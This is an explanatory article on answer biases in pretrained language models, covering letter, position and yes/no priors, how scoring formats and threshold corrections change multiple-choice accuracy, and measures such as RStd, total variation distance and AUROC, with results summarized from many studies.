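# Answer biases in pretrained language models and how to correct multiple-choice scores for them

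## How an answer is read from a language model, and what a bias does to the score

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and returns a probability for every token (a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark) that might come next. Developers first train it to predict a very large body of text, which is called pretraining. A model that has had only this training is a base model. Chat assistants are base models that were trained further to follow instructions. A base model only continues text, so it may follow a question with another question, or with the rest of an imaginary exam paper. To find out what a base model has learned, researchers therefore tend to give it multiple-choice or true/false questions and compare the probabilities of the permitted answers. *In Case You Missed It* (2024), a critique of how people score one science benchmark, lists among this method's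 advantages that it gets meaningful results from base models and that nobody has to extract an answer letter from free text.

The probabilities depend on the question and on things unrelated to it. A model may give "A" more probability than "D", or "True" more than "False", on nearly every item of a test. The answer prior is the part of such a preference that does not depend on the question's content. If it is large, accuracy can fall close to chance even though the model's scores separate right answers from wrong ones quite well.

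### Logits, tokens and prompts

For each token in its vocabulary the network computes a raw score, the logit. The softmax function turns the logits z into probabilities:

p(i) = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

The denominator is the same for every token, so it drops out when one compares two of them. The log-odds score for a true/false question is therefore just a difference of logits:

log p(True) − log p(False) = z_True − z_False

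The log-probability of "True" minus that of "False" is zero when the two answers are equally likely, and 1 when "True" is about 2.7 times as likely. For an answer of several tokens, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) describe the usual procedure in *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models*, and they built it into a widely used evaluation library. They append the answer to the question, run the network once over the whole string, and add up the log-probabilities of the answer's tokens, each conditioned on everything before it.

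The same word can have more than one token. " True" with a leading space and "True" without one are separate vocabulary entries with separate logits, and the end of the prompt determines which gets most of the probability. In *Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques*, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues (2026) found a stray space at the end of the prompts from an earlier study. Tokenizers for the Llama models usually attach a space to the front of the following word, so a prompt that already ends in a space is unusual input for the model, and the most likely continuations were mostly numbers. Removing the space raised accuracy slightly on prompts without examples and more on prompts with randomly labelled examples.

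The two spellings are mutually exclusive continuations, so their probabilities add. If " True" has probability 0.30 and "True" has 0.02, the answer has 0.32. If the log-probabilities are u and v, the log of the summed probability is log(exp(u) + exp(v)), an operation called log-sum-exp. *RBCorr* (Bhatt and Ivanova, 2026) applies it to " Yes" and "Yes" before comparing answers. The leading space also matters when the answers are letters. *Mind the Gap* (2025) reports that treating the space and the answer letter as one token is enough to raise accuracy for every model it tests on MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions in 57 subjects.

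A zero-shot prompt contains the question and no solved examples, while a few-shot prompt puts some solved examples before the question. *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?* (Qian, Samuel and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard reason for including examples, which is that a base model can struggle to infer the task from a short prompt alone. Few-shot prompting is therefore a form of elicitation, or getting a model to show knowledge or ability it already has. Other forms are probing, in which researchers fit a small classifier to the network's internal activations, and light further training. By definition, elicitation cannot add abilities the model lacks. Anthropic notes that an algorithm for labeling examples without human supervision cannot elicit skills that are not salient to the pretrained model, so it would not discover, for example, a user's private fondness for poems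 about the sun. Zero-shot accuracy is a common baseline for elicitation methods, so anything that lowers it makes those methods look better than they are.

### Three ways to score a question

The most common format labels the options with letters. Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) describe the standard version in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*. The prompt gives the question, then the choices after "A.", "B." and so on, and ends with "Answer:". They take the next-token probabilities of the letters and rescale them to sum to one. On a knowledge test, the letter with the highest probability counts as the model's answer. Because the prompt lists all the options, both an option's letter and its place in the list can influence its score.

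A true/false or yes/no format asks the model about one claim at a time. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) use prompts that end in a question, such as whether a sequence of commands is suspicious. Their "truth score" is the log-probability of the positive token minus that of the negative one, which is the same as the log-odds score. The evaluation uses only this score for each claim.

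The remaining format compares the likelihoods of the full option texts, and researchers usually call it cloze scoring. The prompt holds only the question, and the evaluator scores each option separately as a continuation. Letters and list order cannot bias the result, because neither is in the prompt. A different prior comes in, though. Every extra token lowers the total log-probability, which favours short options, and some phrases are likely whatever the question was. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Multiple Choice Question Answering* (2022) describes the latter problem as a confusion between the likelihood of a text as an answer and its likelihood as language. Evaluators handle length by dividing the log-likelihood by the number of characters or tokens. For common phrases, Qian and colleagues include a normalization that subtracts the log-likelihood of the option without the question:

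score(a_i) = log P(a_i | question) − log P(a_i)

This is already a prior correction, applied to the full answer texts instead of the letters. A hybrid format, also tested, lists the options without letters and then scores their full texts.

The format can greatly change how capable a model appears. Biderman and colleagues tested several pretrained models zero-shot on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions. Nearly all the questions have four options, so guessing would score about 25%.

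| Model | Full option text | Option letters |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 38.0% | 26.6% |
| Falcon-7B | 40.2% | 25.9% |
| Llama-2-7B | 43.5% | 42.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 50.1% | 72.4% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 56.7% | 81.3% |

The other column shows that Falcon-7B knows some science, although its letter score alone would suggest that it knows essentially none. An answer prior may not explain the whole gap. A weak model may also fail to connect the letter with the option it stands for, and a single accuracy figure cannot be used to distinguish these failures. Consistent with this pattern, Qian and colleagues found across checkpoints of 26 models with 2 billion parameters each that full-text scoring gave the more informative signal for small models, and that letter scoring became competitive in larger ones.

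### Evidence, prior and threshold

For a question x with two answers, one can write the log-odds score as

s(x) = evidence(x) + b

where evidence(x) varies with the content and b is the answer prior. The form follows from an assumption that Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, make about letters. They take the observed probability of a letter to be proportional to the model's prior for that letter times its belief about the option the letter carries. Take logarithms, subtract one answer's from the other's, and the proportionality factor cancels. What remains is a sum of two log-ratios, one for belief and one for the prior.

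The split between the evidence and b needs a convention, because adding 1 to the evidence for every question and subtracting 1 from b leaves every score unchanged. A natural choice is to set b to the average score over a set of questions in which "True" and "False" are correct equally often. Another is to set b to the score on a prompt with the question blanked out, which may give a different value.

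With no correction, the model's answer is "True" whenever s(x) exceeds 0. Now suppose that someone subtracts an estimate k of the prior. The answer becomes "True" when s(x) − k exceeds 0, which is to say when s(x) exceeds k. Or suppose that they divide the two probabilities by estimated priors π(True) and π(False) and take the larger result. Then "True" wins when

p(True) / π(True) > p(False) / π(False)

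and taking logarithms turns this into s(x) > log π(True) − log π(False). Some methods pass the corrected numbers through another softmax, as in the scheme that Reif and Schwartz (2024), in *Beyond Performance*, describe under the name contextual calibration, but softmax preserves order and leaves the answer alone. Stretching the scores by a positive factor does no more than move the cut-off. So any correction that is the same for every question, and under which a higher score never counts against "True", comes down to choosing a threshold c and answering "True" when s(x) > c. Two methods that arrive at the same c give the same answers throughout, however different their derivations look. Methods that put a question several times with the options reordered are another matter, because they combine several scores per question.

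Adjusting scores for answer length can unintentionally change the threshold. *OLMES* (2024), a proposed evaluation standard, notes that on BoolQ, a yes/no benchmark, dividing log-probabilities by character count slightly helps some models because "yes" is one letter longer than "no". If the two words share all the probability, this division moves the threshold on the log-odds of "yes" from 0 to about −0.28, so "yes" wins once its probability exceeds about 43% instead of 50%.

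An invented example shows how much a wrong threshold can reduce accuracy. Half of the statements in a test are true and half are false. Their scores are normally distributed with standard deviation 1, and the mean is b + 1 for true statements and b − 1 for false ones.

| | b = 0, threshold 0 | b = 2, threshold 0 | b = 2, threshold 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True statements answered correctly | 84.1% | 99.9% | 84.1% |
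| False statements answered correctly | 84.1% | 15.9% | 84.1% |
| Accuracy | 84.1% | 57.9% | 84.1% |
| Share of "True" answers | 50.0% | 92.0% | 50.0% |
| AUROC | 92.1% | 92.1% | 92.1% |

A prior of b = 2 multiplies the odds of "True" by about 7.4. False statements now score 1 on average, and five in six score above zero, so accuracy drops by 26 points. AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen true statement scores above a randomly chosen false one, stays at 92.1%. The difference between two such scores is normal with mean 2 and variance 2 for any b, so it is positive with probability Φ(√2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Because the prior doesn't change how the model ranks the statements, moving the threshold from 0 to 2 restores the lost accuracy.

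Real results can come close to this. In Bhatt and Ivanova's tests, Llama 3.1 8B, a base model, scored 59.0% on a balanced set of yes/no reading questions, with about 91% of its answers on one side. Subtracting an estimated prior raised its accuracy by 28.9 points. But the correction doesn't always help that much when answers are lopsided. On EWoK, a set of questions about everyday situations, the same model put about 80% of its answers on one side, and the same correction raised its accuracy by only 6.6 points, from 65.9%.

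The additive picture also assumes that b is constant. Zheng and colleagues allow the prior to depend on the question, and if it does, a single threshold cannot remove it. Suppose that b in the invented example varied across statements with a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1, independently of the truth. AUROC would fall to 84.1%, and the best accuracy that any fixed threshold could reach would be 76.0%. A poor AUROC may therefore be partly due to an answer prior that varies between questions, which fixed corrections do not remove.

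### The measures

The simplest measure of bias is the share of each answer among the model's choices. It needs no correct answers to compute, but to interpret it one must know how often each answer ought to appear. Total variation distance makes that comparison. With G(a) the share of questions whose correct answer is a, and M(a) the share on which the model chooses a,

TVD = ½ Σ_a |G(a) − M(a)|

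The measure runs from 0, when the two distributions are identical, to 1. In the example with b = 2 and threshold 0, it is 0.42. An excess of "True" and an equal excess of "False" give the same value. Bhatt and Ivanova compute it from the chosen answers, and Reif and Schwartz from the average probabilities. The results can differ a lot. If a model gives "Yes" a probability of 55% on every question, its average probabilities show only a mild bias, but it never answers "No".

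Zheng and colleagues avoid counting answers, since an uneven answer key tilts the counts of even an unbiased model. They work with recalls. The recall r_i is the fraction of questions with correct answer i on which the model chooses i, and their measure is the standard deviation of recalls over the k answers, with r̄ the mean:

RStd = √( (1/k) Σ_i (r_i − r̄)² )

A model that answers "A" to every four-option question has recalls of 1, 0, 0 and 0, and an RStd of 0.43. With two answers, RStd is half the gap between the recalls. In the b = 2 example it is 0.42, which equals the total variation distance because the test has two answers and is balanced. RStd depends on a model's uncertainty as well as its preference for certain letters. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (Ok, Park and Lee, 2026) proves that when every option appears equally often in every position, RStd is the share of questions on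 which the model's choice changes with the order of the options, multiplied by the unevenness of accuracy across letters on those questions. A model whose choice changes often but with a mild preference can therefore have the same RStd as one whose choice changes rarely but with a strong preference.

Balanced accuracy is the mean recall r̄. It equals ordinary accuracy on a test with equal numbers of each answer, but the two can differ greatly on other tests. If 90% of the statements in the invented example are true, with b = 2 and the threshold still at 0, ordinary accuracy is 91.5%, only slightly above the 90% from answering "True" every time. Balanced accuracy is still 57.9%. Moving the threshold to 2 raises balanced accuracy to 84.1% but lowers ordinary accuracy to the same figure. Whether removing a prior raises ordinary accuracy therefore depends partly on the mix of answers in the test,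 and a comparison of accuracies before and after a correction means little unless that mix is known.

AUROC is 50% for scores that carry no information about truth and 100% for scores that separate true from false perfectly. It can exceed the best attainable accuracy. In the example, AUROC is 92.1%, but no threshold gets more than 84.1% of a balanced test right. A high AUROC with a low balanced accuracy points to a misplaced threshold. Computing AUROC requires correct labels, as computing recall does.

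Many papers call prior correction "calibration", a usage that Reif and Schwartz trace to methods for calibrating confidence. In that older sense, a model is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that answers given with 80% probability are right 80% of the time. *Mind the Gap* uses this older sense when it reports that moving the space into the letter token also reduced calibration error in most models. A model with no answer prior can still be badly calibrated in this sense. In the invented example with b = 0, a score of 1 gives "True" a probability of 73%, but 88% of the statements with that score are true.

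## Preferences for letters and for positions in the list

In the usual lettered format, "A" marks the first option and "D" the last. A model that answers "A" too often may be biased toward the letter (token bias), the first place in the list (position bias), or both, and counting its answers doesn't show which. Researchers have easily shown that selection bias exists but have found it much harder to separate into these two parts, and the main studies differ on how far anyone has succeeded.

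### Moving the correct answer

In the best-known demonstration, Zheng and colleagues tested 20 models in 2023, nine of them base models, on MMLU, ARC-Challenge and CommonsenseQA, a benchmark of everyday questions with five options each. They also ran MMLU zero-shot with every correct answer moved to the first position, then to the second, third and fourth. Accuracy changed as follows:

| Model | Type | Original order | All at A | All at B | All at C | All at D |
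|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-30B | base | 53.1% | 68.2% | 54.1% | 50.1% | 41.2% |
| Falcon-40B | base | 51.8% | 46.3% | 45.2% | 64.8% | 47.9% |
| Llama-2-70B | base | 64.0% | 61.5% | 68.6% | 64.1% | 62.0% |
| Falcon-40B-Instruct | tuned | 51.5% | 38.3% | 38.9% | 55.7% | 69.1% |
| Vicuna-33B | tuned | 57.0% | 59.5% | 58.6% | 65.8% | 44.8% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | tuned | 67.2% | 65.3% | 68.5% | 74.2% | 60.9% |

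Llama-30B's score rose 15 points when every correct answer was at A and fell 12 when every correct answer was at D. The favoured position differs between models, even between Falcon-40B and its instruction-tuned version. On 1,000 questions with correct answers split equally among the letters, Llama-30B chose "A" 34.6% of the time and "D" 15.8%, while GPT-3.5-turbo chose "C" most often, at 32.3%.

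When every correct answer is at A, accuracy is the recall of "A", which includes questions on which the model would have answered "A" anyway. The 68.2% therefore does not mean that Llama-30B is more capable than its original score suggests. Averaged over the four positions, accuracy is 53.4% for Llama-30B and 67.2% for GPT-3.5-turbo, almost exactly their original scores. The experiment shows that accuracy depends on the position of the correct answer, but it cannot measure how much the bias lowers accuracy overall.

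Comparisons between models can go badly wrong for the same reason. Alzahrani, Alyahya and colleagues (2024), in *When Benchmarks are Targets*, repeated the experiment on eleven models, seven of them base models. The base model Llama-2-7B came last with 41.8% when MMLU was in its original order, but first with 66.4% when every correct answer was at A. This put it just ahead of Yi-34B, a base model that normally scores 73.4%. Some MMLU options refer to others or to their own place in the list ("All of the above") and make less sense once they move, but that seems unlikely to explain swings of 25 points.

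### Separating the letter from the place

It helps to extend the additive picture from true/false questions. Suppose that an option with content o, letter l and place j gets the score

score = evidence(o) + t(l) + p(j)

where t is the token bias and p the position bias. In the usual format each letter always has the same place, so the answers depend only on the sum t + p. Moving the correct answer doesn't help, because the answer takes on a new letter and a new place at the same time. The two preferences can even cancel. If a model adds 0.5 for the letter "A" and subtracts 0.5 for the first place, its answers in the usual format show neither.

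Zheng and colleagues tried to separate t from p in two ways. They shuffled the letters, so that the list might run B, D, A, C. Each letter then appears in every place, position effects average out, and any remaining imbalance between the letters should reflect token bias. They also removed the letters and had the model answer with the text of an option, which should leave only position bias. The results for GPT-3.5-turbo were:

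| Condition | RStd, MMLU | Accuracy, MMLU | RStd, ARC-Challenge | Accuracy, ARC-Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual format | 5.5 | 67.2% | 3.3 | 84.3% |
| Letters shuffled | 5.1 | 63.9% | 3.7 | 80.3% |
| Letters removed | 1.0 | 66.7% | 0.6 | 84.9% |

Reordering the option letters hardly changed RStd, the standard deviation of the recalls in percentage points, but removing the letters nearly eliminated it. Zheng and colleagues concluded that selection bias is mainly token bias, with a smaller and irregular contribution from position. Numbering the options 1 to 4 lowered RStd on MMLU only to 3.8, and telling the model that the options had been shuffled left it at 6.1.

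The other models support this conclusion less clearly. Removing the letters lowered RStd on MMLU in 18 of the 20 models, by 6.4 points on average over all 20. RStd rose in the other two, both base models, from 7.5 to 9.6 in Llama-2-13B and from 4.1 to 4.9 in Llama-2-70B. Zheng and colleagues take this as a sign that token and position bias may partly cancel. In Llama-30B, the model with the 68.2% figure, RStd fell only from 8.5 to 7.0. By the reasoning behind the test, most of that model's bias would come from position.

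When Zheng and colleagues removed the letters for the open models, they also switched from comparing letter tokens to comparing the length-adjusted likelihoods of the full option texts, so the effects of the two changes are confounded. Alzahrani and colleagues changed only the scoring and kept the letters in the prompt. RStd on MMLU fell from 12.0 to 5.1 in the base model Llama-2-13B and from 16.1 to 3.5 in Llama-2-7B-chat, though it rose from 4.1 to 5.1 in the base model Mistral-7B. RStd can therefore fall substantially even when the letters stay in the prompt.

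This is still compatible with token bias, since a tendency to produce "A" has no effect when the scoring doesn't use the letter. But RStd could also fall with the position bias p unchanged, because full-text scoring brings in preferences for short or common phrases, which may decide more of the answers and leave fewer to position. Accuracy fell by more than 8 points in both Llama models, which fits this second explanation. The GPT-3.5-turbo result is stronger evidence for token bias, because accuracy on MMLU fell by only half a point, but it comes from a single instruction-tuned model.

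Alzahrani and colleagues also repeated the shuffling test, moving each option together with its letter. RStd fell from 11.0 to 1.9 in Llama-2-70B-chat, as one would expect if nearly all its bias came from position. In the base model Llama-2-7B, it rose from 8.5 to 23.7. They judged the test inconclusive because the results varied so much.

Accuracy fell in all eleven models, which further complicates the test. RStd grows with a model's uncertainty as well as with its preferences, as Ok, Park and Lee showed. An odd order of letters may make a model less certain, raising RStd and hiding a fall caused by the loss of position bias. GPT-3.5-turbo lost 3.3 points of accuracy under shuffling, so its RStd could have stayed nearly constant because these two effects offset each other.

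Alzahrani and colleagues then replaced A, B, C and D with "œ", "§", a Cyrillic letter and "ü", which have no natural order. On the full MMLU, RStd rose in ten of the eleven models, for example from 4.1 to 15.9 in Mistral-7B, and stayed at 3.2 in Llama-2-70B. A strong selection bias therefore doesn't depend on familiar letters. However, each symbol had a fixed position, so the test could not separate a preference for a symbol from a preference for its position.

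To test whether models favour particular symbols, Alzahrani and colleagues shuffled the symbols but kept the options in order. They used three MMLU subjects that they had checked for options that refer to each other. RStd fell from 29.5 to 15.8 in Llama-2-70B-chat and rose from 25.8 to 28.6 in Llama-2-7B. The three subjects have about 300 questions in total, or 75 per symbol, which is so few that even an unbiased model would have an RStd of around 5 points or more by chance, so a change of 3 points means little. They concluded that models do favour particular symbols, but acknowledged that they could not say how much each source of bias contributes.

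A larger version of this experiment could probably estimate t and p together, by assigning letters to places at random and computing recall by letter and recall by place from the same answers. Both papers give only one RStd for each shuffled condition. The evidence so far suggests that both biases exist and that token bias is the larger one in GPT-3.5-turbo, but it does not support a general rule about their relative size.

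### Base rates of the letters

One can also look for token bias without asking a question. In *The Base-Rate Effect on LLM Benchmark Performance*, Moore, Roberts and colleagues (2024) used a prompt that listed four lettered options, each reading only "choice", and then asked for the best one. They ran it with the letters in all 24 possible orders and averaged the probability of each letter. Each letter appears equally often in each position, so the average should reflect token bias alone, at least for this prompt.

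All five models tested (GPT-2, Llama 2, Llama 3, Mistral and Solar) gave "A" the highest average. GPT-2 is a base model, but the paper doesn't specify which versions of the other four were tested, except that they were small. Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner also found a lean towards "A" on survey questions.

On MMLU, GPT-2, Mistral and Solar scored best on the letters with higher base rates, with a nearly perfect correlation across subjects. The two Llama models showed no significant relation. Moore and colleagues take the high correlations to suggest a strong causal link, but this seems to go too far, because each correlation rests on four letters, one of which stands well above the rest. The correlations show little more than that models with a high base rate for "A" do best when "A" is correct.

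They also built a test called Nvr-X-MMLU, which has four versions, and in each a different letter is never correct. A model's score is the lowest of its four accuracies. A model that always answers "A" scores about 25% on an ordinary test but zero on the version where "A" is never correct. Every model they tested had its lowest accuracy on that version.

| Model | Ordinary MMLU | "A" never correct | "D" never correct |
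|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 23.1% | 0.7% | 32.4% |
| Llama 2 | 34.8% | 31.4% | 41.7% |
| Llama 3 | 57.4% | 56.0% | 62.9% |
| Mistral | 39.3% | 27.3% | 51.2% |
| Solar | 56.4% | 50.3% | 59.4% |

The lowest score is more like a stress test than a better measure of what a model knows, though Moore and colleagues present it as the latter. Mistral gains no points from its preference for "A" in its 27.3% score, but all the errors that the preference causes still count. Estimating knowledge would require removing the preference from the scores.

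A base rate estimated with one prompt format may also mislead in another, even about which letters the model favors. In a follow-up on Llama 3.1 8B, *Reasoning Beyond Bias* (Moore, Roberts and colleagues, 2024) found that the model gave "A" the highest average probability, followed by "D", "B" and "C". On MMLU, however, it chose "C" most often and "D" least. For these answers, the prompt asked about each letter in turn whether it was the most correct choice, and the letter that made "Yes" most probable counted as the model's answer. When the model reasoned first, it favored "C" even more, choosing it nearly every time. This mismatch doesn't refute the base rates for ordinary letter scoring, because those came from the probabilities of the letters themselves, not the probability of "Yes".

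### Measurements from 2025

Newer tests still find selection bias, mostly in models tuned to follow instructions. In *Benchmarking the Pedagogical Knowledge of Large Language Models*, Lelièvre, Waldock and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark from Chilean teacher exams. For some models, they swapped the correct answer into each of the four positions, with three solved examples in the prompt. Some of these models scored lower when the correct answer was at D. Lelièvre and colleagues contrast this with the preference for "A" in Zheng and colleagues' work, but the results differ less than that suggests, since Llama-30B and GPT-3.5-turbo also chose "D" least.

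Lelièvre and colleagues note that their design cannot separate a preference for a letter from a preference for its place in the list. They also found that ordinary accuracy was very close to the average over the four placements, because the benchmark's correct answers are spread almost evenly across the letters. As with Llama-30B, an even answer key prevents a lucky or unlucky match between the key and the model's preference, but it doesn't correct the answers that the model gets wrong because of that preference. The paper does not identify any of these models as a base model, and the test required them to follow an instruction to reply with only a letter.

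Accuracy gains from reordering the answer options are better evidence that these preferences lower accuracy. Choi, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Selection Bias with Node Pruning and Auxiliary Options*, asked four models each ARC-Challenge question with the options in every possible order and took a majority vote, which raised accuracy for all four. The gain may not come entirely from removing a preference for a letter or position, because voting also averages out errors when a model's answer changes haphazardly with the order.

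Choi and colleagues also counted the answers and found that Llama-3-8B-Instruct favoured "D" and Bloomz-7B, another instruction-tuned model, favoured "A". In both models, the imbalance was greater on questions they got wrong. The additive picture predicts this, because a fixed preference changes the answer most often when the evidence for the options is nearly equal.

The size of the bias depended heavily on how they read the answer. They measured it with the Kullback-Leibler divergence between how often each letter was correct and how often the model chose it, which is zero when the two match. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct on ARC-Challenge, the divergence was 0.494 when they compared logits and 0.007 when they let the model write an answer and matched its words to the options. Accuracy rose from 52.3% to 65.7%. For Mistral-7B-Instruct, the divergence hardly changed, from 0.040 to 0.036, and accuracy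 fell from 67.4% to 55.2%.

Part of the Llama 3 result may be an artefact of the scoring. Choi and colleagues combined "A" with and without a leading space by adding the two logits, which amounts to multiplying the probabilities instead of adding them. A letter can then get the highest score because of a version that the model would almost never produce. The figure of 0.494 is therefore weak evidence about how Llama 3 behaves when someone simply asks it a question.

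### Model size and instruction tuning

Larger base models usually have a smaller RStd. In Zheng and colleagues' zero-shot tests on MMLU, it fell from 18.5 for Llama-7B to 8.3 for Llama-65B, and from 24.2 for Falcon-7B to 6.7 for Falcon-40B. The larger models may not have weaker preferences, because they also know more of the answers, and a preference of the same strength changes fewer choices when the evidence is clear. Falcon-7B scored 24.7%, about what guessing would give, so its preferences determined almost all its choices.

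Whether instruction tuning helps is less clear. Two of the studies measured RStd for the same Llama 2 models, zero-shot on MMLU.

| Model | Zheng and colleagues: base | Zheng and colleagues: chat | Alzahrani and colleagues: base | Alzahrani and colleagues: chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 23.0 | 13.5 | 8.5 | 16.1 |
| Llama-2-13B | 7.5 | 14.3 | 12.0 | 12.8 |
| Llama-2-70B | 4.1 | 12.8 | 3.2 | 11.0 |

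On MMLU, both studies found much more bias in the 70B chat model than in its base model, and larger chat models were little or no less biased than smaller ones. On CommonsenseQA, though, Zheng and colleagues found more bias in the 70B base model (RStd 7.3) than in the chat model (3.1). The two studies' MMLU results differ at 7B, where tuning nearly halved RStd in one study and nearly doubled it in the other.

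The kind of tuning also matters. The Vicuna models are chat models that other developers built from Llama, and Vicuna-7B had an RStd of 5.3 on MMLU, compared with 18.5 for the original Llama-7B. Across the ten pairs of open base and tuned models in Zheng and colleagues' tests, RStd on MMLU was lower after tuning in five and higher in five.

The two groups probably disagree about Llama-2-7B because they worded their prompts differently. Alzahrani and colleagues found that leaving the subject's name out of the instruction lowered this model's RStd from 8.5 to 4.5, and ending the prompt with "Correct Answer:" instead of "Answer:" raised it to 15.1. Both changes moved accuracy by less than half a point. RStd therefore depends on the prompt as well as the model, so a difference of a few points between a base model and its tuned version may disappear if the prompt is reworded.

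The results for models explicitly identified as base models come from the Llama, Falcon, Mistral and Yi families of 2023 and from older models such as GPT-2. Neither of the 2025 studies adds a newer base model. Zheng and colleagues observed that models within the Llama families favour different letters even when trained on the same data, so earlier models give little basis for guessing a newer base model's preference. Researchers have to measure it with the prompt and scoring that their experiment will use.

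## Preferences for "Yes" or "No" and "True" or "False"

Some language models lean toward "Yes", but many lean toward "No", and the same model can change direction when the questions or the prompt change. One might expect models to lean toward "Yes" because they learn from text written by people, who tend to agree with whatever a survey question proposes. Survey researchers call this tendency acquiescence bias, and *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (Braun, 2025) cites an estimate of around 10% for its size.

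### The word, the proposal and the familiar claim

A model that answers "Yes" too often may assign too much probability to the word itself, which is a token bias like a preference for "A". It may instead tend to agree with whatever the question proposes, however the answer is worded. Or it may rate a statement as true because the statement resembles its training text.

Suppose someone asks a model whether it approves of an act and, separately, whether it opposes it. Without a bias, it should answer "yes" to one question and "no" to the other. Two "yes" answers reveal a bias, but it could be toward the word "yes" or toward agreement. Using letters as the answers can distinguish these. If "A" stands for agreement in half the prompts and for disagreement in the rest, a preference for the word "yes" can't affect the answers, and any remaining bias is toward agreement.

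Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, ran both tests on ten recent Claude, GPT and Gemini models, using moral dilemmas. Scores can range from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no bias. Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning scored −0.70 on the yes/no test, a strong pull toward "no", but only +0.04 on the test with letters. GPT-5.6-Luna without reasoning scored −0.03 on the yes/no test and +0.42 with letters. The yes/no score combines the pull toward a word with the pull toward agreeing. Luna may have a pull toward the word "no" that cancels its pull toward agreeing, or its pull toward agreeing may be weaker when the answers are "yes" and "no". Huang's design can't distinguish between these explanations. Huang points out that the pull toward agreeing isn't sycophancy, since no user has expressed a view.

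The two preferences can also run in opposite directions within one model. In *Same Judgment, Different Yes*, Huang, Lu and Cai (2026) gave eight models moral stories in six languages. The yes/no answers leaned toward "no" in all 48 combinations of model and language. On average, the models gave a judgment 22 points less often when it required answering "yes" than when it required answering "no". But when they chose between letters that stood for full propositions, they leaned slightly toward the proposition that contained the question's own term, such as "wrong" after a question about whether an act was wrong.

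A model may also judge a statement by how familiar it sounds. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) tests for this with a prompt whose solved examples are all obvious claims, such as "The Renaissance began in Japan", which is false and sounds false. The test items are common misconceptions and surprising truths, such as "A day on Mercury lasts longer than a year on Mercury". A model that goes by what sounds true will do badly on these items. Performance went up and down during pretraining instead of improving steadily. A model that relies on familiarity need not say "True" too often, because it rejects surprising truths as well as accepting misconceptions. Preferences for a word and for agreeing both belong to the answer prior, but familiarity changes the evidence for each statement separately, so no single threshold corrects it.

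### Base models on balanced questions

The best measurements for base models come from two papers by Bhatt and Ivanova. In *Estimating and Correcting Yes-No Bias in Language Models* (2025), they tested 16 models from the Falcon, Qwen, MPT and OLMo families, half of them base models and half instruction-tuned. They used two sets of questions with equal numbers of "Yes" and "No" answers. The questions in COMPS are about whether things have certain properties, such as whether an iguana or a trolley basks in the sun. Each question in EWoK is about a situation described in one sentence.

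Whether a model leaned toward "Yes" or "No" depended on the questions and the prompt. When the prompt held only the question, all four families leaned toward "Yes" on COMPS, but three of them leaned toward "No" on EWoK. Adding an instruction and two solved examples reversed the direction in some cases. MPT went from a slight "Yes" lean to a "No" lean on COMPS, and Falcon also switched from "Yes" to "No" on EWoK. Within a family, the base and tuned models leaned the same way when given the same question set and prompt, but the tuned models leaned less. If bias is the share of "Yes" answers minus the share of "No" answers, tuning reduced it by an average of 0.16 on COMPS and 0.04 on EWoK when the prompt had no examples.

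In their later RBCorr paper, Bhatt and Ivanova tested 12 newer models, again half base and half tuned, from the Falcon 3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3.1 families. They added arithmetic questions and the bAbI reading questions, and balanced all four sets. They found a moderate lean toward "No" across all the models when the prompt included an instruction and two examples. Larger and tuned models usually leaned less.

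The accuracy and total variation distance reported for Llama 3.1 8B before any correction are enough to recover its accuracy r₁ on questions where the favoured answer is correct and its accuracy r₂ on the rest. On a balanced test, the favoured answer makes up (r₁ + 1 − r₂)/2 of the model's answers, and the distance is this share minus one half. Overall accuracy is (r₁ + r₂)/2, so r₁ is accuracy plus the distance, and r₂ is accuracy minus the distance.

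| Questions | Version | Accuracy | Favoured answer correct (r₁) | Other answer correct (r₂) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | base | 74.2% | 94.5% | 53.9% |
| Arithmetic | tuned | 78.8% | 94.7% | 62.9% |
| bAbI | base | 59.0% | 100.0% | 18.0% |
| bAbI | tuned | 86.6% | 99.7% | 73.5% |
| COMPS | base | 79.0% | 97.5% | 60.5% |
| COMPS | tuned | 86.3% | 89.9% | 82.7% |
| EWoK | base | 65.9% | 96.4% | 35.4% |
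| EWoK | tuned | 75.0% | 87.2% | 62.8% |

On bAbI, nearly all the base model's errors came from giving its favoured answer when the other was correct. It rarely gave the less favoured answer, but was right almost every time it did. The tuned model's 27.6-point advantage on this set therefore can't be read as an equally large difference in knowledge.

### Rewording the question

Braun's study is the most direct attempt to find acquiescence in models. It covers five instruction-tuned models and questions about legal texts, with seven tasks in English, one in German and one in Polish. The neutral wording offers two options, for example whether a contract clause is "Valid" or "Void". Other wordings ask whether the clause is valid, whether the model agrees that it is valid, or whether it disagrees. These are some of the counts for the 3,394 English questions:

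| Model | Neutral: first option | Neutral: second option | "Is it …?": "No" | "Do you disagree …?": "No" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2,915 | 479 | 1,391 | 1,390 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 2,704 | 690 | 2,088 | 734 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 2,985 | 409 | 996 | 1,605 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 1,768 | 1,626 | 2,131 | 269 |
| GPT-4o | 2,129 | 1,265 | 2,145 | 1,476 |

In the plain yes/no form, "No" is equivalent to the second option. Switching to this form raised the number of negative answers by 31% (Llama-3.3-70B) to 203% (Mistral). This is strong evidence against a human-like tendency to agree, at least on these tasks.

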